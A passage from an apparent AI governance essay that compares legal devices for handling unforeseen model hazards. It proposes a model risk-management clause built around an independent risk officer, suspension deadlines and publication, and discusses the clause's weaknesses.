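Of these, a knowledge requirement reduces coverage the most. In export law, it determines whether the exporter has any duty, so an exporter who never thought of a danger doesn't have to do anything. A developer's framework could use it more narrowly, to decide only whether anyone deserves a penalty. Staff would then have to look for dangers and act on any they found, but nobody would be penalized for honestly missing one.

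A correction period also works best as a limit on penalties. A developer that misreads a clause can fix its procedures in 30 days with little harm, but it can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A long correction period also lets a company ignore the clause until someone complains. California's privacy law guaranteed businesses 30 days to correct a violation until 2023, when changes approved by voters ended the guarantee.

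Notices and advisory opinions are both precise, but a notice requires its sender to discover the danger, while an opinion requires the customer to ask. Customers may be reluctant to ask because they would have to reveal their plans. The US Department of Justice has offered opinions on its foreign bribery law since 1980 but has issued fewer than two a year on average. A developer might get more questions if it promised not to punish customers for asking, and it could publish the answers without names so that others could use them.

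A feasibility test protects a developer from impossible demands, but the developer knows its own costs better than any reviewer and may exaggerate them. The test also works badly for a danger with no known remedy. The clause should still cover such a danger, so the decision should go to someone more senior.

Only conversion makes the framework more predictable without giving up coverage, because the open clause still covers whatever comes next. This fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues to start with principles and add rules later. In the example with invented costs, the developer should write a threshold once it expects more than 20 further cases of the same kind. If that kind of case could kill thousands of people, however, one near-disaster should be enough.

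### A model clause

A developer could combine these devices as follows:

1. *Search.* Before each major release, outside experts spend at least 500 hours looking for dangers without a list. The company may not suppress what they find.
2. *Trigger.* The clause applies when an employee or one of these experts reports in writing a credible way for a model to contribute to severe harm that no listed threshold covers. Harm is severe if it is as grave as the harms on the list, even if nobody can measure it in deaths or money.
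3. *Interim duty.* Within two working days, the risk officer suspends the release or use in question, or records why this is unnecessary.
4. *Decision-maker.* The risk officer has no responsibility for products or sales and reports to the board. Only the board may overrule the officer, and it must give written reasons.
5. *Deadline.* Within 30 days, the officer lifts the suspension, requires a feasible safeguard, or asks the board to withhold the model. An unreleased model stays unreleased until someone decides. A customer's suspension ends after 30 days unless the officer renews it with reasons.
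6. *Publication.* Every six months, the company publishes each decision and the reasons for it. It gives any details that would help a misuser to an outside reviewer instead. After three similar cases, or one near-disaster, it adds the hazard to its list or explains why not.
7. *Limits.* The company punishes nobody for an honest report or an honest failure to foresee a danger. Nothing in this clause relaxes a duty that applies to a listed hazard.

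Suppose a tester reports on Monday that a new model could crash a stock market using only legal trades. By Wednesday the risk officer must either delay the release or explain why not. Over the next month the officer might consult a stock exchange and require the company to keep the model away from live trading accounts. Within six months outsiders could read about the danger and the safeguard, but not the trading strategy.

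The trigger threshold is low because the first consequence is mild. A tester needs a credible account, not proof, and the officer can dismiss a weak one in a paragraph. The two time limits differ because the company controls how quickly it investigates. If it is slow, it should accept the delay to its own release, but a customer shouldn't lose access indefinitely.

The clause doesn't specify any safeguards, and Schuett and colleagues give a good reason for this when they discuss misuse. They argue that the best techniques are likely to change, so a standard should set the objective and let developers choose the method. The officer is separate from sales, an idea adapted from Campos and colleagues, who want an independent audit function that can challenge decisions and a board that oversees how senior managers handle risk.

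The clause covers an unforeseen hazard only if someone finds it, and 500 hours is not long to examine a general-purpose model. If none of the experts knows about electricity grids, they will probably miss a danger to the grid. Officers could also disagree about what counts as "as grave as". One might think that helping a president defy an election result is as grave as a biological attack, while another might see it as a matter for the courts.

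The officer works for the company, and the directors who can overrule the officer may want the release to go ahead. Publication discourages a bad decision, but readers will have only the company's account of the decision unless the outside reviewer also sees the evidence.

Employees could also misuse the reporting process. A team that dislikes a project might file ten plausible reports in a week, and an officer with two days for each would soon copy the same explanation into all of them. The company could let the officer combine similar reports, but a careless officer might then dismiss a good report along with nine bad ones.

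For a model with published weights, the clause works only before release. Competition is also a problem. Most companies can tolerate a 30-day delay, but withholding a model altogether could let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason for abandoning its implied promise to pause, and a board could use the same argument whenever the risk officer asked it to withhold a model.

Unless a law requires the clause, the company can also repeal it. A promise of 60 days' public notice before any change would give employees and outsiders time to object, but the company could withdraw that promise too.
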